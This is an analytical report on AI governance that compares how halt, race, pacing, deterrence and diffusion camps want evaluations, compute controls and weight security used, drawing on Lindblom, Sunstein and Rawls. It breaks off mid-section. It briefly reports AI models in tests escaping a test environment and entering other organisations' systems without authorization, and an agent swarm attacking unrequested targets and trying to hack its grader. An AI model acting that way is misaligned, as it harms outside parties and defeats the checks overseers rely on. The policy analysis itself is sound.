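# Agreement on Means with Disagreement on Ends in AI Governance

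## The camps, the shared measures, and the difference between means and ends

AI governance covers the laws, company commitments and international agreements people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. The people who argue over it have goals ranging from stopping the most advanced work to winning a race for it, yet they often ask for the same few measures. On 29 September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary safety commitments whose title uses President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled, saying the companies were "accepting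 responsibility" for safety.

Amodei and Sacks both welcomed the same page, but Amodei hopes it leads to slower development under law, while Sacks hopes it makes such law unnecessary. In this report, an instrument is a policy measure considered apart from its purpose, such as mandatory testing or a limit on chip exports. An end is the outcome someone wants the instrument to achieve, such as a halt to development or a national lead.

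### Four camps and their ends

The halt camp wants developers to stop work towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until someone can show that it is safe. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who began working in 2001 on how to design a benevolent AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down" (Justen, *A guide to the AI tribes*). Nobody from this camp signed the Accord, whose signatories all build AI or sell the chips for it.

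The race camp wants its own country, usually the United States, to reach the most advanced AI first. Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI "czar", is a representative member. Fortune (2026) reported his jibe that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for queues and forms. Members of the camp differ in what they want. Hausenloy (2025), an independent policy researcher, describes "Accelerate America" hawks, who want nothing to hold up American laboratories, and "Obstruct China" hawks, who care less about winning than about making sure that China loses. Hausenloy also describes Silicon Valley investors who bring up China largely to avoid regulation.

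Amodei belongs to the pacing camp, which wants companies to slow work at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) so that safety research keeps up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and outsiders confirm that they have done so. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Aligning a model means getting it to do what its makers intend, including when they are not watching. In a related petition in July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories had asked Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control.

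The diffusion camp wants powerful AI to be as widely available as possible, and would rather have governments regulate how people use it than how companies build it. Much of its case concerns open weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a company that releases them lets anyone with enough hardware download, modify and run the model. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, a representative figure, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" in July 2026 as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

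Few people fit into a single camp. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but rejects a pause, partly on the ground that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is a race argument. In an earlier company statement, he supported Trump's efforts to expand the American energy supply "in order to win the AI race". Nvidia's Jensen Huang rallied other companies behind a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which combines diffusion with the race. OpenAI's Sam Altman backs investment in open models while selling closed ones, and told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the employees' pacing petition. It is safer to treat the camps as names for ends than as lists of members, since one person can hold two of these ends and may not know which matters more until they have to give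 one up.

Talk of a common end can mislead in the same way. Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", but they favor opposite policies for doing it. Security hawks and many AI safety advocates want strict export controls to deny China advanced chips, while Sacks's allies want to sell chips liberally so that the rest of the world builds on American technology. These groups declare the same end but support contradictory means, which is the reverse of the Accord.

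### Evaluations, compute controls and weight security

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To find out what it can do, testers might ask it to break into a practice network. To find out what it tends to do, they might give it an ordinary job with an obstacle in the way and see whether it breaks a rule to get past. A single test can give both kinds of evidence, sometimes by accident. For example, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models, during tests of hacking skill, reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorization.

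Testing a model and deciding what to do about the result are separate steps, but they are easy to confuse because proposals usually contain both. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal would also let the government block a model that the assessment shows to be unacceptably risky. Someone could support the testing but oppose the power to block, and many people take roughly that position.

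Compute controls are rules on who may buy, hold or use large amounts of AI computing power. The most familiar kind is export controls, which the United States uses to limit the chips its companies may sell abroad. In April 2025, for instance, the Trump administration put strict controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. A government could also apply compute controls at home, such as by requiring a licence for the largest training runs.

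People in the field measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days of continuous use. (The similar-looking FLOPS usually means operations per second.) The total appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model yet to evaluate. But it is a crude proxy for how dangerous a model is, because a better training method can produce a more dangerous model with the same number of operations.

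Weight security is the protection of a model's weights against theft or leakage. Anyone who copies these files has the finished model without the cost of training it, and can then try to remove its safeguards through further training. Amodei's proposal includes strong security standards for companies that build advanced models, with regular attempts by friendly testers to break in. Of the three measures, this one fits the diffusion camp's position least well, since a company that publishes its weights no longer needs to protect them from theft. The pacing camp replies that publication is also irreversible. Kimi K3, a Chinese model of 2026, reached frontier-level performance with open weights, and no company can monitor or recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

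The overlap between the lists was already clear in July 2025, when the White House published a strategy titled *Winning the Race*, a frank statement of the race camp's end. The same day, Anthropic, whose chief executive now leads the argument for slowing down, welcomed the plan's recommendations on safety testing and security and asked the government to add strict export controls.

### Values, goals and facts

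When two people support the same measure but want different things from it, they may disagree at any of three levels, and evidence can do more to resolve the disagreement at some levels than at others.

Some people in the AI debate differ about final values, the things that a person cares about for their own sake. The founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement that emerged in late 2022, took a "post-humanist" view that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies behind to spread to the stars. According to Hausenloy, religious traditionalists on the American right regard the attempt to build "machine gods" as potential heresy. Proof that superintelligence would be perfectly obedient would not reconcile them, because neither side was mainly worried about disobedience.

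More often the dispute is over intermediate goals, such as whether to lead, slow down or stop. People want these because they expect them to bring something else, such as national security, survival, or time for democratic debate. A national lead, for example, is an end that export controls serve, but it is also a means to security. Nearly all the ends that divide the halt, race and pacing camps are intermediate in this way. The camps may therefore share most of their final values, and a camp can change its intermediate goal without changing those values.

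Disagreements about facts can produce such changes. The two facts that matter most are how hard alignment is and how soon very powerful AI will arrive. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, as fast as possible, because people were suffering and it would solve their problems. Then he worked on how to make such a machine benevolent, never found an answer that satisfied him, and ended up wanting to stop its development altogether. His concern for human beings looks much the same at both times, but his estimate of the difficulty changed.

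Amodei says explicitly that his position depends on a factual belief. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On paper, then, this belief is much of what keeps him out of the halt camp. He has already changed his position once for a factual reason. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, and that this is no longer so. At the other extreme, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. If they are right, there is no approaching superintelligence to halt, and much less reason to race.

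Real disputes usually involve more than one level of disagreement. Axios describes the rival manifestos of July 2026 as "competing theories of danger". Zuckerberg and Huang fear that a small group of gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei fears that its capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Events could correct the forecasts in this dispute, but they may not change either side's judgement about which disaster would be worse.

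### The thesis: a conflict postponed

This report tests the thesis that agreement on instruments only postpones the conflict over ends, which returns when somebody has to use those instruments.

Suppose that outside evaluators find that a new American model can plan an attack on a power grid and sometimes conceals what it is doing. All four camps could have supported the test, but even a good report of the findings would not settle which response is right. The halt camp would see grounds for stopping work on anything stronger. The pacing camp would hold the model back until its makers had fixed the fault and the evaluators had checked the repair. Someone in the race camp might want the fault patched quickly and the model put to work for the armed forces before China has its equal. Someone in the diffusion camp might want power grid defenders to have the model as soon as possible.

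Compute controls raise the same difficulty. The obstructionist hawks in Hausenloy's account favour evaluations, export controls and private weights because these would preserve an American lead. He places at the far end of the same group those who want the United States to restrain its own work on superintelligence in return for a verifiable international agreement, with inspections modelled on those in nuclear treaties. Many of the tools for tracking chips and checking training runs could serve either policy. Whether to apply them only to a rival or to everyone is a separate decision, which the people who built them together may never have discussed.

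The thesis could be wrong. New evidence might bring the camps together before the hard decision comes, or an instrument might give each camp enough of what it wants that none thinks the rest is worth fighting over. The thesis could also be right but matter less than it seems, if the instruments are in place by the time the conflict returns and would not have existed without the agreement on means.

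Some people who take the problem seriously want to agree on measures now and argue about purposes later. Altman leans this way. He has talked with the White House about building the tools to "pace" development, so that the government keeps the option of using them. The Accord's signatories took a similar approach when they wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. On this view, time is short, and a government without tests, chip records or secure laboratories can neither slow down nor lead with any confidence.

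Others want to agree on a measure's purpose first, because whoever controls the measure when it is used will decide what it is for. A 2025 forecast by Hausenloy shows why they worry. He expected that once the dangers became obvious, the accelerationists would call for superficial guardrails and sound like the security hawks while carrying on with business as usual. The shared vocabulary would then hide the disagreement from the people who most needed to know about it.

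Camps can also leave the purpose open and agree in advance on the conditions for using an instrument. They can do this with a trigger threshold, a stated condition that, once met, requires or permits somebody to use the instrument. In one version that Hausenloy describes, the United States would publish limits on AI development, such as the size of a training run, and commit beforehand to countermeasures against China, ranging from economic sanctions to cyber operations. Camps that accept a threshold have to agree on where it lies and what happens when someone crosses it, but not on why it matters. The dispute over ends may still come back while they are drafting it.

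## What each camp wants the shared measures for

The halt camp's fullest plan is a draft treaty with a commentary on every article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. They acknowledge that this would give up the American lead. A slightly different text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

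The race camp has two main texts. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that the United States had to reach it before China did. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says little about superintelligence and aims for American dominance of the whole industry, from chips to exports.

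Amodei's pacing plan grew over the course of 2026. In June he wanted outsiders to test models before release. By September he thought this was not enough, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

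1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

In November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

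*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) falls outside the four camps. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want stability between states and expect deterrence to provide it, because a state that knows its rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance is unlikely to attempt one. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction.

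Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out the diffusion camp's theory. They want societies to become resilient to AI's harms instead of trying to limit who has AI. The open-weights letter of July 2026 is the camp's main political document.

### Evaluations

All these plans leave room for some kind of testing, but they differ over what a good result should allow a developer to do.

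Under the halt plan, a developer could not earn permission for a larger model by passing tests. A technical body would test models that members had trained within the agreed limits and use the results to decide whether the limits needed to change. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so the limit must be conservative and set in advance. They add that controls on training alone would no longer be enough once someone had trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by being run. The If Anyone Builds It draft also lets inspectors pause a permitted training run if they see worrying abilities or behavior.

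This camp fears that passing a test would serve as a certificate. When Amodei's June essay appeared, Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that a rule about deployment does not restrict development.

In that essay Amodei modelled the power to block a release on aircraft regulation. A government could also withdraw an unsafe system after release, as it can ground an airliner. The embedded evaluators he proposed in September work inside the company, as some banking supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. They examine the training process as well as the finished model, and check whether the company is doing what it promised. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. So he now wants evaluations partly to find dangers and partly to prove to competitors that a company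 has slowed down.

He also worries that officials might use testing to block models out of political favoritism, and he wants safeguards against that. Another risk is that the rules might become fixed on the wrong dangers. He concluded from Anthropic's own voluntary policy that requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest dangers are left out.

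The Action Plan gave testing a narrower purpose. The White House wanted a centre in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to examine Chinese models for security flaws and signs of Communist Party censorship. The results would inform the government and perhaps put customers off Chinese products. The plan did not make release depend on the results, and a test that delayed an American model while a Chinese one went on sale would defeat the plan's purpose. Aschenbrenner also wanted hard tests, but during the sprint, so that alignment failures would show up in the laboratory first. He thought a comfortable lead would leave a few months to fix them.

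Anthropic's submission to the White House before the plan came out shows how the purposes can blur. It asked for government agencies that could evaluate "both domestic and foreign AI models" and presented this as part of keeping American technological leadership. Anthropic later noted that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The company thus helped put testing into the race camp's main document, using that camp's own argument.

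Deterrence requires different information, because a state that intends to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance has to know when the bid is close to succeeding. Evaluations that each side conducts in secret would not provide that information, even if the tests were excellent.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can determine whether a model is safe by testing only the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is in marketing or running a fraud. They would rather have governments collect evidence of harm in actual use, for example through incident reporting. They think evaluations fail when used to decide who may build or release a model, which is the use Amodei proposed in June.

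### Compute controls

A register of chips is the clearest example of one measure with two uses. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives each member 120 days to report every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would cover companies and universities but hardly any individuals. Members would list the chips' location and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could then monitor how the chips were used, for example by installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring electricity use, or rerunning a declared job elsewhere to check whether the owner had described it truthfully. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch it off.

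This draft also contains export controls. Members could normally sell chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. A country would face these restrictions for refusing to join. Scher and colleagues make China one of the agreement's two leaders, and inspectors would visit both American and Chinese data centres.

The race camp has a different reason for wanting to know where chips are. The Action Plan recommended exploring location verification, a feature that lets a chip report roughly where it is, so that officials could make sure advanced chips were not in countries of concern. Officials would scrutinize foreign buyers but not American laboratories. The halt camp asks Washington for the same feature. Among the steps governments could take immediately, *An International Agreement* recommends a federal interagency group to develop location verification quickly.

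The resulting register would not serve both camps equally well. Export officials mostly need to track chips that leave the country, while a halt depends on finding chips that already exist, including those at home, because a secret project could use old ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They give little weight to software tracking, since an owner can decline to install the update. They also expect each great power to suspect the other of hiding chips, so a register that only Washington could check would not reassure Beijing. A halt would need on-site inspections, which the race camp has no reason to allow.

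Scher and colleagues would count it as a failure if the shared measures were used to "race ahead while slowing opponents", which is one of the strategies they reject. One of the works they cite for that strategy is an essay Amodei published in 2024. The race camp would count it as a failure if a control meant to hold back China ended up limiting American training runs.

The purpose behind the export controls had already changed once, by one critic's account. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy discussion in 2021 and 2022 began with how to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, then narrowed to China as the state that might misuse it or reach the most powerful systems first. The export controls of October 2022 followed.

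In June, Amodei proposed that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. He rejects the case Sacks's allies make for liberal chip sales, and would consider selling chips for market share a failure, because he compares AI with nuclear weapons, not telephone networks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to account for AI chips as they do for fissile material, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. Their plan could allow China plenty of chips, as long as China and the United States could see and threaten each other's largest data centres.

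The halt plan's draft also prohibits research that would make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which none of the other plans does. It needs this ban because, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. Without the ban, a limit on cluster size would have to shrink at the same rate. After three years the sixteen-chip limit would fall to less than one chip (16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6), and inspectors would have to start looking at ordinary computers. Someone who supports a chip register to win a race, or even to slow one down, has not agreed to a ban on research.

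### Weight security and RAND's levels

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways in which someone might steal a model's weights and defined five levels of protection. Each level corresponds to the kind of attacker that a company could probably keep out:

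- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who are looking for any easy target.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and most disloyal insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the leading state intelligence services.
- Level 5 stops an operation to which such a service gives top priority, perhaps with a thousand skilled people and a billion dollars.

At the higher levels, a company has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and physically limit how fast data can leave the building, so that copying a very large file would take too long. At level 5, it would keep its most sensitive work on isolated networks. RAND judged that level out of reach in 2024 and expected companies to need help from government security agencies to get there.

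A racer wants the upper levels because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. Aschenbrenner complained that the leading laboratories were giving their secrets away to the Chinese Communist Party, and he worried as much about training methods as about model weights.

A halter wants the same levels because a thief could take a model out of the monitored system and run it on hidden chips without inspectors knowing. *An International Agreement* therefore lists better security for current and future AI projects among its immediate measures, to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

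For the pacing camp, theft of model weights would give away the time gained by a slowdown. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (Yang Liang 杨亮, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. A delay for security is one of the few steps that a halter, a pacer and a security-minded racer could all support, although the racer would want it to be short.

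The camps agree less about who should have access to the models. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires members to give the international agency copies of a model in training on request, and supervised access to the data. A racer would see giving an American model to an agency that China helps run as the breach that level 5 is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan. Under the plan, the tests take place in facilities that the coalition runs or monitors, and members can't access one another's models unless the owner agrees.

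Deterrence has a similar difficulty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want model weights kept from terrorists and rogue states, and RAND's middle security levels would do much of that. But if a state could hide its best project from every foreign intelligence service, its rivals would not know when to threaten it. Such secrecy would suit a state trying to win the AI race, but it could make stability through deterrence harder to maintain.

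### Open weights

The diffusion camp does not accept the third measure in the form the others want, and it has doubts about the second. Narayanan and Kapoor treat export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open weights as versions of a single policy, which they call nonproliferation. They oppose it mainly because it becomes harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and because it concentrates AI in a few companies, so that one failure or theft can do great damage. They would instead strengthen defences where attacks arrive, for example by checking software for flaws.

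The halt camp draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation about cost. If training gets cheaper every year, Scher and colleagues argue, governments must also stop the research that makes it cheaper. They think defence will not be enough, because some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, are much easier to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would win in the end, AI may be able to attack power or banking systems before anyone has finished fixing their vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree here about how well defence can work, and evidence could partly settle that question.

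The open-weights letter that Huang championed avoids much of this argument. It appeals to the race camp by tying publication to American leadership. It had a receptive audience, since the previous year's Action Plan had also encouraged American developers to release open models. The White House could therefore use the same document to support open weights and ask for stronger protection of American AI against theft. That is consistent if companies publish their lesser models and guard the best ones, but someone still has to decide which models to publish. Huang also has a commercial interest in open weights, because people who download a model need chips to run it.

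| Plan (end) | Evaluations | Compute controls | Weight security | A use it would call a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (halt) | Check whether the limits are strict enough | Inspect every member's clusters and refuse chips to outsiders | Keep models inside the monitored system | A passed test becomes permission to build, or controls bind only a rival |
| Aschenbrenner and the AI Action Plan (race) | Find security risks, including in Chinese models | Keep advanced chips from China | Keep rivals from stealing the lead | A measure delays American developers |
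| Amodei (pacing) | Block dangerous releases and verify that companies slow down | Preserve a lead that leaves room to slow down | Keep thieves from using up the time gained | Testing becomes box-ticking or political, or chip sales close the gap |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (deterrence) | Warn of a bid for dominance | Account for chips and keep them from rogue actors | Keep weights from terrorists and rogue states | A state hides a bid for dominance |
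| Narayanan and Kapoor (diffusion) | Gather evidence of harm in use | Mostly opposed | Opposed to any duty to keep weights closed | A measure decides who may build AI |

### Export controls and coordination with China

Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", two aims that appear to conflict. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the September essay he asked the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. He also called for action against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad.

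He has supported such controls for longer than he has supported slowing down. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the frontier, he wrote that this made export controls "even more existentially important". ChinaTalk raised the remark in an interview with him. Anthropic's essay on two scenarios for 2028 presents AI as a race and argues that democracies must lead, that their lead depends on computing power, and that export controls protect that lead. Since September, the same controls have had a second purpose.

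He gives three reasons for combining the controls with coordination. First, the controls give democracies a lead, which lets them slow down without an authoritarian state getting to powerful AI first. Second, the controls disadvantage countries that stay outside the coalition he proposed in June, which he hopes the whole world will eventually join. Third, he thinks China has its own reasons for restraint. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he said in December that the realistic prospect was a slowdown in which democracies constrain China and China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party.

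In the same statement he said that a global pause including China was worth attempting, though the chances were "very low". A week earlier he had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He seems to find a pause undesirable mainly if China does not join it.

Critics on the race side reject the slowdown itself, as in Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Critics in China reject the controls. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article from the state-run Global Times on People's Daily Online, quotes an expert who calls Amodei's language about China "hostile" and "groundless". A freelance policy adviser makes a more sympathetic version of the point in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), arguing that nobody should expect China to negotiate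 after being called a "grave danger", and that such language may make the Western public less willing to cooperate.

Official protests are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. In the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But neither country would have to give anything up for a hotline, so it is not much evidence for his side either.

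In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the value of the US lead. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but also says that the United States must have it first. Bauschard asks why we should assume the United States will still control the technology if it becomes as powerful as Amodei expects. Amodei can answer that the United States can use its lead to work on safety before that point. Whether this answer holds depends on how long the lead is and how much time safety work needs. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for safety work. On those figures, the lead would be shorter than the slowdown unless the controls lengthened it or China slowed down too.

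Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the work will take many years, longer than any plausible lead would allow. He would use nearly the same tools in a different order. The United States would pause first, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down. Compared with Amodei's order, Lifland's makes the offer to China more credible, but the United States would lose some of its lead if China refused.

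The two halves of Amodei's policy are compatible if China can earn relief from the controls by accepting limits on AI. Under the halt draft, for example, China could normally buy chips from the other members once it joined and accepted inspection. Amodei's June coalition was open to countries that are "less naturally aligned", but its members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The Communist Party may well read that as a demand to change how it governs. If the controls stay in place whatever China does about AI safety, they can still protect an American lead, but they give Beijing no reason to slow down.

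## The case for agreeing on measures and leaving purposes open

Amodei and Sacks may never agree on what safety tests are ultimately for. If governments had to wait for them to agree, there would be no tests in the meantime. Decades before anyone applied the argument to AI, scholars of politics and law defended acting without settling such questions.

### Agreement as the test of a policy

The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, described two ways an official might set inflation policy, which he called the root method and the branch method. Under the root method, the official would rank every value at stake, such as full employment and protecting small savings. They would then list every possible policy, including abolishing all markets and abolishing all controls, and choose the one that served those values best. Under the branch method, the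 official would pick a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, and expect to return to the problem later.

Lindblom thought no one could apply the root method to a complex question. The method also fails when people disagree about values. If a good policy is one that achieves its objective, people with different objectives have no common standard for judging it. They can still agree on the policy itself, and Lindblom proposed this agreement as the test of a good policy. His example was old-age insurance. Congress kept extending it, reportedly because liberals wanted stronger federal welfare programs and conservatives wanted unions to stop demanding private pensions. Labor mediators had similarly noticed that two sides that could not agree on what would make a settlement fair could often accept a particular settlement. Lindblom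 concluded that trying to win the other side over on ends as well "would accomplish nothing" except needless controversy.

Agreement on a measure can be evidence that the measure is good. If someone who wants to halt AI development and someone who wants to race ahead both examine a measure, and each concludes that it serves their own end, then it has passed two checks by people looking for different faults. Lindblom defended agreement on stronger grounds, arguing that objectives have no validity beyond people's agreement on them, so the root method depends on agreement too. The case made here does not need that claim, which is hard to accept in the AI debate because human survival would not matter less if fewer people cared about it.

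Lindblom's test also requires critics of a policy to name a better one, not just show that the policy fails to achieve something important. A halter who rejects a chip register because racers also want one would have to name an alternative that could get enough support to pass.

In a later paper, *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) pointed out that one person's means can be another's end. One official wants lower taxes for their own sake, and another wants them to reach full employment. Lindblom argued that a government like the American one survives by using such agreement where it finds it, and that requiring the two officials to agree on ends as well would endanger political stability. An American lead in AI can also be either a means or an end. Aschenbrenner treats it as the thing to secure, while Amodei wants it partly so that companies have room to slow down.

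Lindblom also doubted that people know their values well enough to settle them in advance. Few people know how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they face actual policies that trade one for the other. Probably just as few know how many months of an American lead they would give up for a given reduction in risk. If an evaluation showed how much a particular delay would reduce risk, they would have a specific choice to make, and some might change their minds.

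In the same 1961 paper, Lindblom also cautioned that officials sometimes agree because of "common ignorance", when they have all missed the issue that would have divided them. Agreement also tests a policy only for the people who take part. If every camp in Washington supported a chip control, that would be little evidence that China would accept it.

A more serious difficulty is that muddling through depends on correcting mistakes later. Lindblom imagined a highway program whose planners ignore its effect on churchgoing. Years later, churchmen notice people driving on Sundays and look for a remedy. He thought policy as a whole could be rational in this way, even though each decision neglected something. But the halt camp fears a mistake that nobody would survive to correct, and publishing weights, the diffusion camp's main measure, is also irreversible. Lindblom's argument therefore works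 much better for building a testing centre than for deciding whether to train a superintelligence.

### How judges agree without sharing a theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, found a similar practice in the courts. He used the phrase mainly for agreement on a particular outcome among people who disagree about the deeper reasons for it. Judges decide who wins a case and explain the decision narrowly. If they disagree about an abstract principle, they look for something more specific that they can all accept.

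Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that people can agree that 60 miles an hour is a sensible speed limit, and that it applies to a defendant named Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. They can also agree to protect an endangered species when one values nature for its own sake, another wants a stable ecosystem, and a third hopes the species will yield a medicine.

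Sunstein gives two main reasons for leaving deeper questions alone. The first is time, since judges sit in groups and have many cases to decide, and they could not finish if each case required them to settle what liberty or equality means. The second is respect, since people who have to go on living together should be reluctant to attack one another's deepest commitments when the case does not require it. In the AI debate, likewise, a religious traditionalist who regards machine gods as heresy and an engineer who hopes to build one can both vote to protect model weights without renouncing their beliefs.

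Sunstein admits limits to the idea. Judges sometimes need broad principles to decide a case, and he advises them to be only as abstract as the case demands. He thinks principles deserve respect unless they are invidious or plainly confused. He also accepts that broad principles have a large and proper role in democratic politics. This last concession weakens the argument as applied to AI policy, because legislatures and treaty negotiators will write most of the rules, and they have more time and authority than judges to argue about what the rules are for.

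Another difference is that Sunstein's judges agree on an outcome, while halters and racers who support the same tests have agreed on a step that comes before the outcome. Once a court finds that Jones was speeding, Jones pays the fine and the case is over. When Congress sets up a centre to test AI models, someone still has to decide what to do with the results.

### Consensus or truce

John Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked what makes an agreement last among people with different beliefs. He warned that an arrangement based only on the interests of individuals or groups is "a mere modus vivendi", a truce that lasts only while circumstances happen to favor it. Two churches that tolerate each other only because neither can suppress the other have a modus vivendi, but if each finds reasons in its own faith to think toleration is right, they have an overlapping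 consensus. According to *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, Rawls expected such a consensus to survive a shift in power because its members support it on moral grounds.

Sunstein notes that Rawls was more interested in people who disagree about particular cases but can agree on abstract principles, while he himself was more interested in the reverse. The camps in AI governance are closer to Sunstein's case because they share a list of measures.

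Rawls's distinction still provides a useful test: what would each camp do if it became much stronger? The agreement to keep model weights from terrorists would probably pass, because halters, pacers and racers all think it wrong to let a terrorist group have a dangerous model, and none would drop the protection after winning an election. The agreement on evaluations would be less likely to pass. Racers with full control of policy would have a reason to weaken a test that began to delay American models. Halters in control would keep the tests but stop letting developers treat a pass as permission. Most of the agreement on instruments looks like a modus vivendi.

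An agreement on measures can be useful even if it is only a truce between parties with different purposes. Some political theorists reject Rawls's low opinion of truces, and formal models of democracy suggest that self-interested citizens can maintain a stable arrangement even as power shifts between them. Some coalitions without a common aim have lasted a long time. A truce may also last long enough for a government to hire people to test AI systems.

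### From constitutional law to AI policy

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two AI policy researchers, proposed using Sunstein's idea to bring together two groups of their colleagues. One group worked on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance. The other worked on what might happen if AI came to match or exceed human abilities.

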